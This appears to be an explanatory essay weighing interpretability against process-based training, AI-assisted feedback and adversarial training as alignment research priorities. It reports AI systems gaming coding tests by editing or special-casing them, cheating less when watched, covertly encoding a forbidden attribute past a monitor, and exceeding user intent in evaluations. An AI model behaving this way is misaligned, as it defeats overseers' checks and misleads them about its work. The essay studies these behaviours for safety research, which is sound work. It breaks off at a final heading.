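# Interpretability compared with process-based training, AI-assisted feedback and adversarial training as a use of alignment research effort

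## The four methods and the question of where extra effort does most good

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, but they disagree about method. Interpretability researchers examine the internal computations of a model, the neural network at the core of an AI system, to explain or predict what it will do. The other three methods change how developers train a model and judge its behaviour. Process-based training rewards a model for plans that a supervisor approves, AI-assisted feedback uses AI systems to help judge a model's work, and adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Researchers are scarce, and someone who spends next year on interpretability can't spend it on the other methods. Funders and laboratories therefore have to ask where one more year of a researcher's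 time would do most good, which is a narrower question than which method is best.

### Why good behaviour under supervision can mislead

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces answers or actions, a supervisor (a person, an automatic test or another model) scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the procedure responds only to the scores, it can lead to reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as earning a high reward in a way the model's designer would not want if they understood it.

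For example, a developer might give a coding model a specification, a set of tests and an instruction not to change the tests, then accept the work if the tests pass. The model can pass them by writing a correct program, but also by editing the test file or adding a line that recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, calls the edit "test-oracle tampering" and the added line "visible-test overfitting".

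To measure how often models cheat on coding tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the specification, so that a program could pass only by violating it. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range, and the altered test expects 3 where the right count is 2. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76 percent of such tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of those from short programming puzzles.

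Newer models differ sharply in how often they cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models twenty small tasks of this kind, with 120 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. When the experimenters added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, no model cheated in any of 280 further attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, which are easy to fix with clearer wording, but only if the developer has foreseen the conflict.

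Exploits are a harder problem when the supervisor misses them. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined code that appears to work while corrupting the development environment so that its results look better than they are. A supervisor who rewards that code reinforces the model's habit of looking for exploits that supervisors overlook. If the supervisor penalises the exploits that are found, one model may stop tampering because it has learned to follow the specification, while another may stop because it has learned when tampering gets caught. Both models earn the same scores in training, but they behave differently when deployment brings an opportunity that never arose in training.

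The coding experiment shows some sign of this sensitivity to being watched. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent of attempts without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change, and in 75 percent with it. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it. The other cheating models did not respond to the notice, and Ozer and Nti's preregistered test of its effect, which covered five of the models, did not reach significance. The finding is therefore exploratory and limited to two models.

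Hidden tests help somewhat, but someone still has to think of the right ones. *SpecBench* (2026) defines a coding agent's reward hacking gap as Δ = s_val − s_test, its score on the tests it works against minus its score on tests held back. A large gap reveals a program that fits the visible tests and little else. The harm may also extend beyond bad code. *Truthgate* (2026), another study of cheating by coding agents, cites evidence that reward hacks learned in real coding environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour.

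### Where each method intervenes

Interpretability starts from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception. A probe trained on enough examples of honest and special-cased code might flag tampering that a reviewer of the finished program would miss. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behaviour, for instance to make special-casing rarer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which a person can label. A researcher could look for a feature that becomes active when the model writes code for one particular test. Researchers use these tools to answer particular questions, whereas ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer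 most of what a network computes. All of this work is white-box, meaning it needs the model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

Process-based training changes what earns the reward. The coding model proposes a plan, such as "implement the specification and report the fourth test as faulty", and a supervisor rewards the plan if it makes sense. Whether the tests later pass does not affect the reward, so the model earns nothing extra by editing the test file.

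The label "process-based" is also used for training that scores each step of a piece of reasoning as correct or incorrect. Step-by-step scores do not by themselves remove the incentive to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that first wrote its own tests, earning reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of all the steps, which encourages early steps that make later rewards easy to collect, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. In their alternative, each step earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and observed results do not feed back into that judgement. Easy tests then brought no advantage. In the comparison with interpretability, process-based training means training like this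 alternative, in which an overseer approves steps or plans without regard to how they turn out.

AI-assisted feedback still bases the reward on the supervisor's verdict, but tries to improve that verdict. In one version, a second model reads the coding model's changes, points to the line that checks for the tested input, and explains to a human judge why it matters. Other versions break the program into pieces small enough to check, or have two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

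In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that lead the coding model to tamper, then penalise the tampering there. Among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, Ozer and Nti found that telling a model it had failed repeatedly and drawn criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. A developer would therefore want to include the repeated-failure message in training.

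Much of the evidence on all these methods comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test ways of finding or removing it. Farquhar and colleagues use the term for their whole test-writing set-up. Evidence also often comes from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Reading this reasoning is a black-box method and is sometimes revealing. In 454 of the 467 cheating attempts that Ozer and Nti collected, two AI judges agreed that the model recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. They found a clear explanation of the conflict in only 142 of the final reports to the user.

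### Where the comparison comes from

Early comparisons evaluated whole plans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) evaluates each plan on four criteria. The first two are whether people would be happy with a model that really pursued the training objective (outer alignment) and whether training produces a model that pursues that objective (inner alignment). The other two are whether a leading developer could train this way without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

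These plans combine the methods. In one, two copies of a model debate before a human judge, and each may inspect the other's internals for signs of deception. Another plan can combine all four methods. It trains a model on the approval of a human who has a model's help, and adds relaxed adversarial training, which is meant to cover dangerous situations that nobody can produce as actual inputs. It may also include a check on the model's internals.

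Hubinger arranged the plans for ease of teaching and did not rank them. His judgements often depend on how a plan's parts fit together. He thought, for example, that inspecting a model after training could plausibly reveal that it had learned a flawed stand-in for the intended goal, but would probably fail if the model was actively trying to fool the inspection tools. Inspecting the model during training, and using the results to shape it, might prevent such a model from arising, at the risk of producing one whose internals merely look safe. This analysis is useful to someone building one of these systems, but it doesn't tell a funder who can pay one more salary whether to spend it on inspection tools or on debate.

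Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came closer to that question by treating the methods as separate tools. He imagined a company that expects to be able, within a year, to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The company has more than six months but less than two years to prepare before a rival is likely to deploy such a system. A method that needs a decade of basic research is therefore of little use to it, however good the method might eventually become.

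He hoped above all that decoding internal states would provide a test of whether a model has deceptive intent and, at its most ambitious, a readable and editable version of the model's program. He expected the result to fall somewhere between a success big enough to make up for many other problems and no progress at all. He thought a total lack of progress would weaken nearly every other measure, since AI systems monitoring one another could rely only on behaviour and incentives.

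He hoped that process-based systems, which are rewarded for their plans, would have little reason to manipulate the outside world and could cheat only by winning approval for a bad plan. He listed them among "limited" systems, which give up some capability for safety, and did not think limited systems were very likely to be enough for everything the company needed.

He regarded the use of varied AI systems to check each other, which he called AI checks and balances, as central. If it worked, AI systems could take over much of the work of aligning their successors. He thought it could fail if human judges were unable to tell which of two disagreeing systems was right, or if the systems colluded. He said he was unsure about adversarial training. Done thoroughly, it might leave a model never confident that an apparent chance to seize control was real, but a capable enough model might instead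 work out that the penalised cases were all tests and behave differently once deployed.

Together, these doubts make the risk very uncertain. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10 percent or above 90. In a later essay, *Success without dignity*, he still thought that aligning roughly human-level systems could plausibly be trivial or "fiendishly hard". Such wide uncertainty is a reason to keep several methods going, and his company does invest in all of them, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to put into each.

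### Total value and marginal value

Where extra effort does most good depends on marginal value, which is the expected benefit of one more unit of effort given the effort already under way. This can differ greatly from total value, the benefit of everything done so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people working on AI-assisted feedback have cut the share of tampered programs that reach users from 20 percent to 8 percent, and that one more person would cut it by a further 0.02 percentage points. Suppose also that five people working on probes have cut it from 8 percent to 7 percent, and that a sixth would cut it by another 0.15 points. The next person would then do more than seven times as much good working on probes as on feedback, even though feedback has done twelve times as much good so far.

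Different numbers would reverse the answer. A method may receive little effort relative to the importance of the problem because people have tried it and found that it does not work. A crowded method can still have plenty left to do. Karnofsky, for example, thought adversarial training could absorb almost any amount of resources in the search for ever more exotic inputs. The number of people working on a method is therefore a poor guide on its own to the value of adding more effort, and a full formula for marginal value also has to include the chance that the method works at all.

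The answer also depends on who is asking. A funder wants to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, so it has to guess what laboratories will do with their own money. Karnofsky argued that a careful company would train, test and check its AI systems well past the point that making a useful product could easily justify. Companies have a commercial interest in funding the work up to that point, so a grant probably adds more beyond it.

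A laboratory controls the weights and the training runs, can combine methods on a single model, and ends up with a worse product if a safety method reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with their method, because today's risks are too limited to justify a possible loss of performance, but they want researchers to explore it before much stronger systems arrive. The same advice could therefore lead a laboratory to leave the method out of its next product and a funder planning five years ahead to pay for research on it.

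Skills and access limit what an individual researcher can work on, even before they estimate the value of each option. Black-box experiments can be very cheap. Ozer and Nti spent 14.23 US dollars on the 600 attempts in their main coding experiment. But two of the models they studied returned only summaries of their reasoning, and outsiders who use a model through a company's interface cannot train a probe on its activations. Researchers outside the laboratories therefore mostly have to do white-box work on models whose weights are public.

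## The case for putting interpretability first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked academics, independent researchers and rival laboratories to put more effort into looking inside models. He described AI models as grown more than built, because developers set the conditions of training but nobody designs how the resulting billions of numbers work. He traced many risks, from deception to misuse, to this opacity. He wanted a check-up like an MRI scan that would probably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

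Amodei thought interpretability was arguably more important than the constant stream of new models, but he did not call it the only safeguard. The forum essay *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* goes further, arguing that interpretability must be the central technical priority in AI safety and that work on it should continue even during a pause in AI development.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 ways interpretability research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. A small discussion group rated them, and the top-rated idea was that interpretability speeds up other alignment research by showing why a model gave a bad answer. Checking a model for deception came second. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

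In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through that list item by item and concluded that other methods can usually achieve the goals of interpretability better. His critique is relevant to all three main arguments for putting interpretability first.

### Whether behaviour can expose a deceptive model

The argument about deception starts from the two coding models that stop tampering for different reasons, one to follow the specification and the other to avoid getting caught. It runs:

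1. Developers train on behaviour, so training can produce either model.
2. The second model has every reason to act like the first under test, so more tests of behaviour may never separate them.
3. The two models differ somewhere inside, and training gave the second no practice in hiding the difference, because the training signal responds to outputs and not to how the network represents its thoughts.
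4. A good enough examination of the internals can therefore separate models that behaviour cannot.

Amodei compared behavioural tests for deceit to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Nanda supported the third step by imagining sophisticated aliens reading his mind. He wrote that he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools.

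The third step holds only while developers keep interpretability out of the training signal. Machine-learning researchers fit a model to a training set and then measure its performance on a test set not used in training. Amodei wanted interpretability to be the test set for alignment, with the other methods as the training set. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train on the findings of interpretability tools. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often while producing one model, since each correction leaks a little information about the test into training.

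Other members of Nanda's discussion group took the opposite view. They thought a model that expected a scan might learn to act on ready-made habits, with no deceptive thought when it acted. They preferred to use interpretability tools during training, to steer it away from clumsy deceivers before a skilled one could develop. The two camps would build different things, and training against a tool would stop it from being the independent test that the first camp wants.

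Segerie doubted that a scan would find much. He quoted Evan Hubinger's point that a model need not be planning a betrayal before it has an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot need not be planning what to do in a jungle. He added that a model must represent lying somehow in order to recognise it, so an active "lying" feature does not show that the model is lying. He suggested that a supervisor could more easily read what the model writes. A model probably cannot plan a takeover within a single forward pass, the one sweep through the network that produces the next piece of text, so it would have to write down parts of its plan. Segerie gave a hypothesis of this kind a probability of about 60 percent, while Fabien Roger, who proposed it, gave it 20 percent.

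In a later review of his own essay, Segerie softened his claim that auditing deception with interpretability was out of reach. He still thought that auditing without it was much simpler, because the first major demonstrations of deceptive behaviour came from prompting and behavioural analysis. But his alternative does not fully answer the argument about deception. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique of the safety report that Anthropic published with that model, objects that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. It adds that the report underestimates evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The second step of the argument therefore holds up fairly well, but the fourth is doubtful because it depends on much better tools than those Segerie was criticising.

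### Whether knowing the cause gives a better repair

Penalizing a model for tampering may leave the internal cause of the tampering in place. Researchers who found that cause could change it directly, then check whether it was gone. Such a repair should hold even in situations that training never covered. Amodei compared this process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. He also hoped that seeing inside models would let developers block jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time as they do now.

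There is some evidence that changing a model's internals alters its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, it began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Finding and removing a harmful goal is much harder than amplifying a feature like this one.

Segerie asked whether simpler methods would have worked as well as published interpretability-based repairs. In one repair, researchers removed trees from an image generator's pictures of churches by finding the units that drew them and switching those units off. Segerie replied that a developer who wants to exclude a kind of image can leave it out of the training data. His more serious objection was that such methods start from a visible failure. The researchers needed pictures with trees to find the units that drew them, but if a model successfully hides its misbehaviour,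 researchers have no examples to work from. Ordinary training is therefore an alternative for visible failures, and the argument from repair is weakest for hidden deception, the problem that makes interpretability seem most necessary.

Ordinary methods have fixed at least one safety problem. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described how OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals. Potts, an interpretability researcher himself, wrote that he still had no safety success story for interpretability.

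Steering may also share the weaknesses of prompting. A commenter on *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* worried that pushing a model towards "be nice" might push it towards looking nice to humans. Segerie became more hopeful about steering in a later review, which cites a company's report that steering with sparse autoencoder features worked on very long prompts, where models tend to ignore written instructions.

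### Whether one tool can serve many tasks

The third argument is that interpretability has many uses. Alignment researchers need to audit models, improve supervision, give regulators evidence and anticipate new abilities. Not knowing what happens inside a network makes all of these harder, so one advance in interpretability could help with all of them. Amodei also cited uses outside alignment, such as scientific discovery and mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation.

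Segerie replied that it is better to pursue each aim directly, and for most items on Nanda's list he named a more direct route.

| Benefit claimed for interpretability | Segerie's more direct route |
|---|---|
| Checking a finished model for misalignment | Behavioural evaluations |
| Training models to do the right thing for the right reasons | Process-based training and other ways to improve supervision |
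| Giving companies and regulators a standard | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Helping rival developers to trust one another | Governance work and outreach to experts |
| Predicting future systems | New research papers and measurements of behaviour |

On prediction, Segerie discussed induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Researchers had cited them as evidence that abilities can appear suddenly during training. Segerie answered that researchers detect the sudden change by measuring behaviour, and that interpretability only explains it afterwards.

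Interpretability could be the best use of research effort even if another method beats it in every comparison in the table, because the same work can help with several tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher-year on a direct route brings 10 units of benefit for one task, while a year on interpretability brings 3 units for each of five tasks, or 15 in total. But those five benefits depend on the same tools and would fail together. If the tools have a probability p of working, the expected benefit is 15p, so the direct route is better if p is below two thirds. Breadth is therefore a good reason to work on interpretability only for someone who is fairly confident that the tools will work.

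### Whether anyone can list the uses beforehand

Richard Ngo, in a comment on Segerie's essay, rejected this way of reasoning about new science. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He considered interpretability the clearest route to a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought this was enough reason to recommend it.

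Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, since almost any basic science might have unforeseeable uses, and that only arguments about a particular line of research can show whether it is promising. Potts also used history to argue for unforeseeable uses, citing number theory, which seemed useless before modern encryption, and neural networks themselves. Such lists include only the obscure fields that later proved useful, so they show that dismissing a field is risky but not how likely a field is to succeed.

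Segerie had reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. Given numbers like these, Ngo agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. His argument supports having a field of interpretability, but he did not claim that the next junior researcher should join it.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more practical version of the reply. He saw interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new things researchers could do to a model and build other methods on. One example was a debate like the one in Hubinger's plan, where models can also examine each other's internals, though he was unsure how much this would add to cross-examination. He favoured testing the tools on practical tasks, since a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. Nanda later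 wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

### Arguments that interpretability is impossible in principle

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers two arguments that interpretability tools can never work, however much effort goes into them. The first, from cryptography, is that a network has enough freedom to hide a deceptive program so well that no feasible inspection could find it. The essay accepts this, but distinguishes what a network could contain from what training is likely to put there. Similarly, no general method can verify every possible program, but people do verify important real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel.

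The second argument concerns how much work interpretability would take. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Segerie's essay, estimated that a very ambitious explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that safety may not need such detail. An engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain. Deception is also a large-scale behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active for each word a model produces, checking them all might take little work.

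Potts added that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

These replies show that success is possible, but not that it is likely. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* gives none of these hopeful scenarios more than even odds, and says that they do not make interpretability more important than black-box testing. It expresses the most sympathy for the objection that interpretability will arrive too late.

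### The forecast for 2027

Amodei's own dates make that objection hard to dismiss. He thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the scan would arrive at least three years after the systems for which it is most needed. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but the entire lead would be shorter than that gap. He added that each partial advance would help. Anthropic also aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

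As of October 2026 that goal is not yet due, but Anthropic's published plans suggest a more modest role for interpretability. The May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set 1 October as the target for systematic alignment assessments. These assessments examine a model's behaviour and "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and Anthropic planned to validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models. The roadmap's goal sets no standard of reliability for the interpretability part. AI itself seems closer to Amodei's timetable than interpretability does, since Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

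Anthropic's April 2026 description of Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of what interpretability tools contribute now. *Section 4a: Alignment Assessment*, which summarises part of the model's system card, reports that the model publicly posted confidential code against the user's intent and, when asked to end one evaluation, ended everyone's. Analysis of the model's internals found features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation active during such episodes. This was useful because the behaviour alone might have looked like carelessness. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. Amodei had expected interpretability to be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, but in these episodes the misbehaviour was already visible and the tools helped to interpret it.

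### Whether interpretability also speeds up capabilities

Learning how a network works may help someone build a more powerful one. Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability would be easier to use for improving capabilities than for improving safety, since developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. He pointed out that the study of induction heads had already led to better architectures. He feared that interpretability would become too dangerous to publish as soon as it became useful.

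Potts cites the same work on induction heads as a success. He defends the field against the charge that it has produced no improvements, with examples that include better image classifiers and new kinds of language model. Some of his evidence that the field is useful therefore also supports Segerie's objection.

How much interpretability boosts capabilities matters more than whether it does so at all. In his later review, Segerie thought he had probably been wrong about publication, and wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities so far. He would not be very surprised, though, if it one day led to a way of training models on much less data. Shah had pointed out that the objection applies to any technique for building aligned models. It counts against interpretability in particular only if interpretability helps capabilities more than other methods do for the same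 gain in safety, and Segerie did not make that comparison.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and told competitors to invest more if they disliked this. If he is right about the market, companies have a reason to fund this work themselves, so a grant for the same work will add less.

### What remains if no method is reliable

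In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, who by then ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave up his earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. He roughly defined high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expected neither approach to reach it for superintelligent systems without a fundamental breakthrough.

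Nanda thought that failing to find misalignment in a model is weak evidence that it is aligned. Networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and the tools that separate them make errors and miss things. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing against which to check their explanations. A model also seems to have many half-learned rules and special cases alongside its tidy mechanisms, so finding no deception in the tidy part doesn't rule it out in the rest. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools misread them. Nanda was more hopeful about demonstrating that a model is misaligned, but these problems undermine the use Amodei most wanted for the scan, which was to clear a model for release.

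A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could avoid having to prove a negative by running only the part they understood. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far covered more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. Nanda thought the understood part might still contain something harmful that nobody had recognised.

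He nevertheless wanted interpretability among the safeguards, mainly because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods. The probability that two checks both miss a dangerous model is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In another example with invented numbers, a behavioural test misses 10 percent of dangerous models. A second behavioural test also misses 10 percent, but it misses 80 percent of the models that fooled the first, because the same pretence fools both. Together the two tests miss 8 percent. If the second test is replaced with a probe that misses 40 percent of dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, the first test and the probe together miss only 4 percent, even though the probe alone misses four times as many dangerous models as the test it replaced.

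Nanda also had other uses in mind. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, and when one detects something, it can trigger a check that needs more compute. Interpretability might also change whether a model represents its situation as a test, or suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers could verify in other ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours later that year, he called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. By December, his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it could test against concrete safety goals (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

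This is a reason to include interpretability but not to put it first. Nanda said that interpretability was probably not his first choice for the early transformative systems that most concerned him, and that monitoring written reasoning looked like an easier gain. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when behavioural tests began to fail.

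That day could come sooner if models stop reasoning in words. One commenter on Nanda's post thought it reasonably likely that the systems most in need of control would reason in an internal code that people cannot read. Segerie wants developers to avoid such designs for this reason. If developers adopt them anyway, people will lose the easiest alternative to interpretability, which is reading the model's reasoning, and the case for putting interpretability first will become much stronger.

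## The case for process-based training

Interpretability is mainly a way to find out what training has produced, while process-based training is a way to avoid rewarding tampering and deception. The argument is that a model never rewarded for results has less reason to manipulate its supervisors or surroundings to get them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process-based training in 2022 for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them", so developers reward stand-ins that measure whether things seem good. As systems become more capable, they put more effort into raising those measures. A capable system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the job. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because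 they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to trust AI systems for the same reason. They also expected process-based training to help with tasks where results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades.

Karnofsky's version is less strict. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to split a task into small steps that people understand and to limit the opaque computation in between. Karnofsky would let the model think in any way, as long as its reward comes from a person's approval of the plan. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who discussed the idea with Karnofsky at length, gives an example in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. A model could think for five hours, unobserved and cut off from the internet, then propose sending an email, and the training would still count as process-based.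 Because nobody has to understand the model's thinking, the safety of this version depends on how the reward is calculated.

### How the two schemes assign reward

Suppose a model works through a task in T steps, and r_i is the reward that arrives at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with everything that follows:

credit for step i = r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

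The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In pure outcome-based training only the finished work earns a score, so every reward before r_T is zero and each step gets its credit from the end of the episode. Process-based training stops the sum at the current step and adds a supervisor's forecast:

credit for step i = I_i + A_i

I_i is the immediate reward, and A_i is the supervisor's approval, given without seeing what the step leads to.

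This matters most when the supervisor can't tell a good step from a bad one. A coding model might begin with either of two harmless-looking helper functions, one of which will later let it overwrite failed test results. The supervisor sees nothing wrong and scores both 0.8. If the honest route then earns 0.7 on average and the dishonest route earns 1, ordinary reinforcement learning (with γ = 1) credits the honest start with 1.5 and the dishonest start with 1.8, so it teaches the model to cheat. Under the second formula both starts earn 0.8, so training doesn't favor either, even though the supervisor never noticed the trick.

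Farquhar and colleagues proved a general form of this. At each step, a model under their scheme has an incentive to influence the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later situations or rewards. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because a model may have picked up a habit of cheating somewhere else.

### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

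The first large experiments on rewarding steps used school mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of these problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer was reached through at least one wrong step. The second measure interested them for safety reasons, because checking only the final answer misses such errors.

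| Training | Wrong final answer | Flawed steps behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers, with a learned scorer choosing among 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a scorer trained on human labels for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Rewards from a scorer trained only on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

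Feedback on steps greatly improved the reasoning but made little difference to the answers. However, the last row shows that a scorer trained only on final answers gave most of the benefit. Its judgements agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the labels used to train it, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to the dataset. Their figures for flawed reasoning are also noisy, because they come from 200 problems per model and the human raters often disagreed.

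Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. They trained one scorer on steps and another on final answers, had a model write many solutions to each problem, and selected the solution each scorer rated highest. The step-trained scorer's selections were correct on 78 percent of problems; the Longterm Wiki gives the figures as 78.2 percent for the step-trained scorer and 72.4 percent for the answer-trained one. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the gap grew with the number of solutions per problem. The company called this a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

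These experiments are weaker evidence for the safety argument than their name suggests. The comparison on competition problems tested how well two scorers ranked finished solutions, and a model solving such problems has no sensor to corrupt. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode in one of their methods, so later rewards did not reinforce earlier steps, but they acknowledged that their dataset was too limited for studying certain safety problems. The experiments do show that feedback on steps can improve reasoning without making answers worse, at least where people can say which steps are correct.

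### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the safety argument. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), applies the second formula. In practice, they split each recorded episode into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward if it wasn't already there, and ran the usual training algorithm. In the two experiments with language models, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards from later steps were credited to earlier ones.

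The test-writing experiment gave the clearest result. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was asked for a sorting function. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward during training, but its programs did better on high-quality held-out tests.

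In a second experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

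0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that ceiling while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably and an English applicant's with doubts. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

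The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode once it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both. MONA agents didn't learn to do this, and training with MONA also stopped an agent that began by cheating every time from doing it.

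This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence about large agents, since the language-model tasks had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by current standards. The experimenters designed all three settings so that a known form of cheating would be rewarded. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions between two agents, ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the collusion they expected, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

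MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model can still write special cases for the tests into its program, and a model can still use flattery in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the supervisor can judge accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that improve the supervisor's judgement.

### Approval that depends on results

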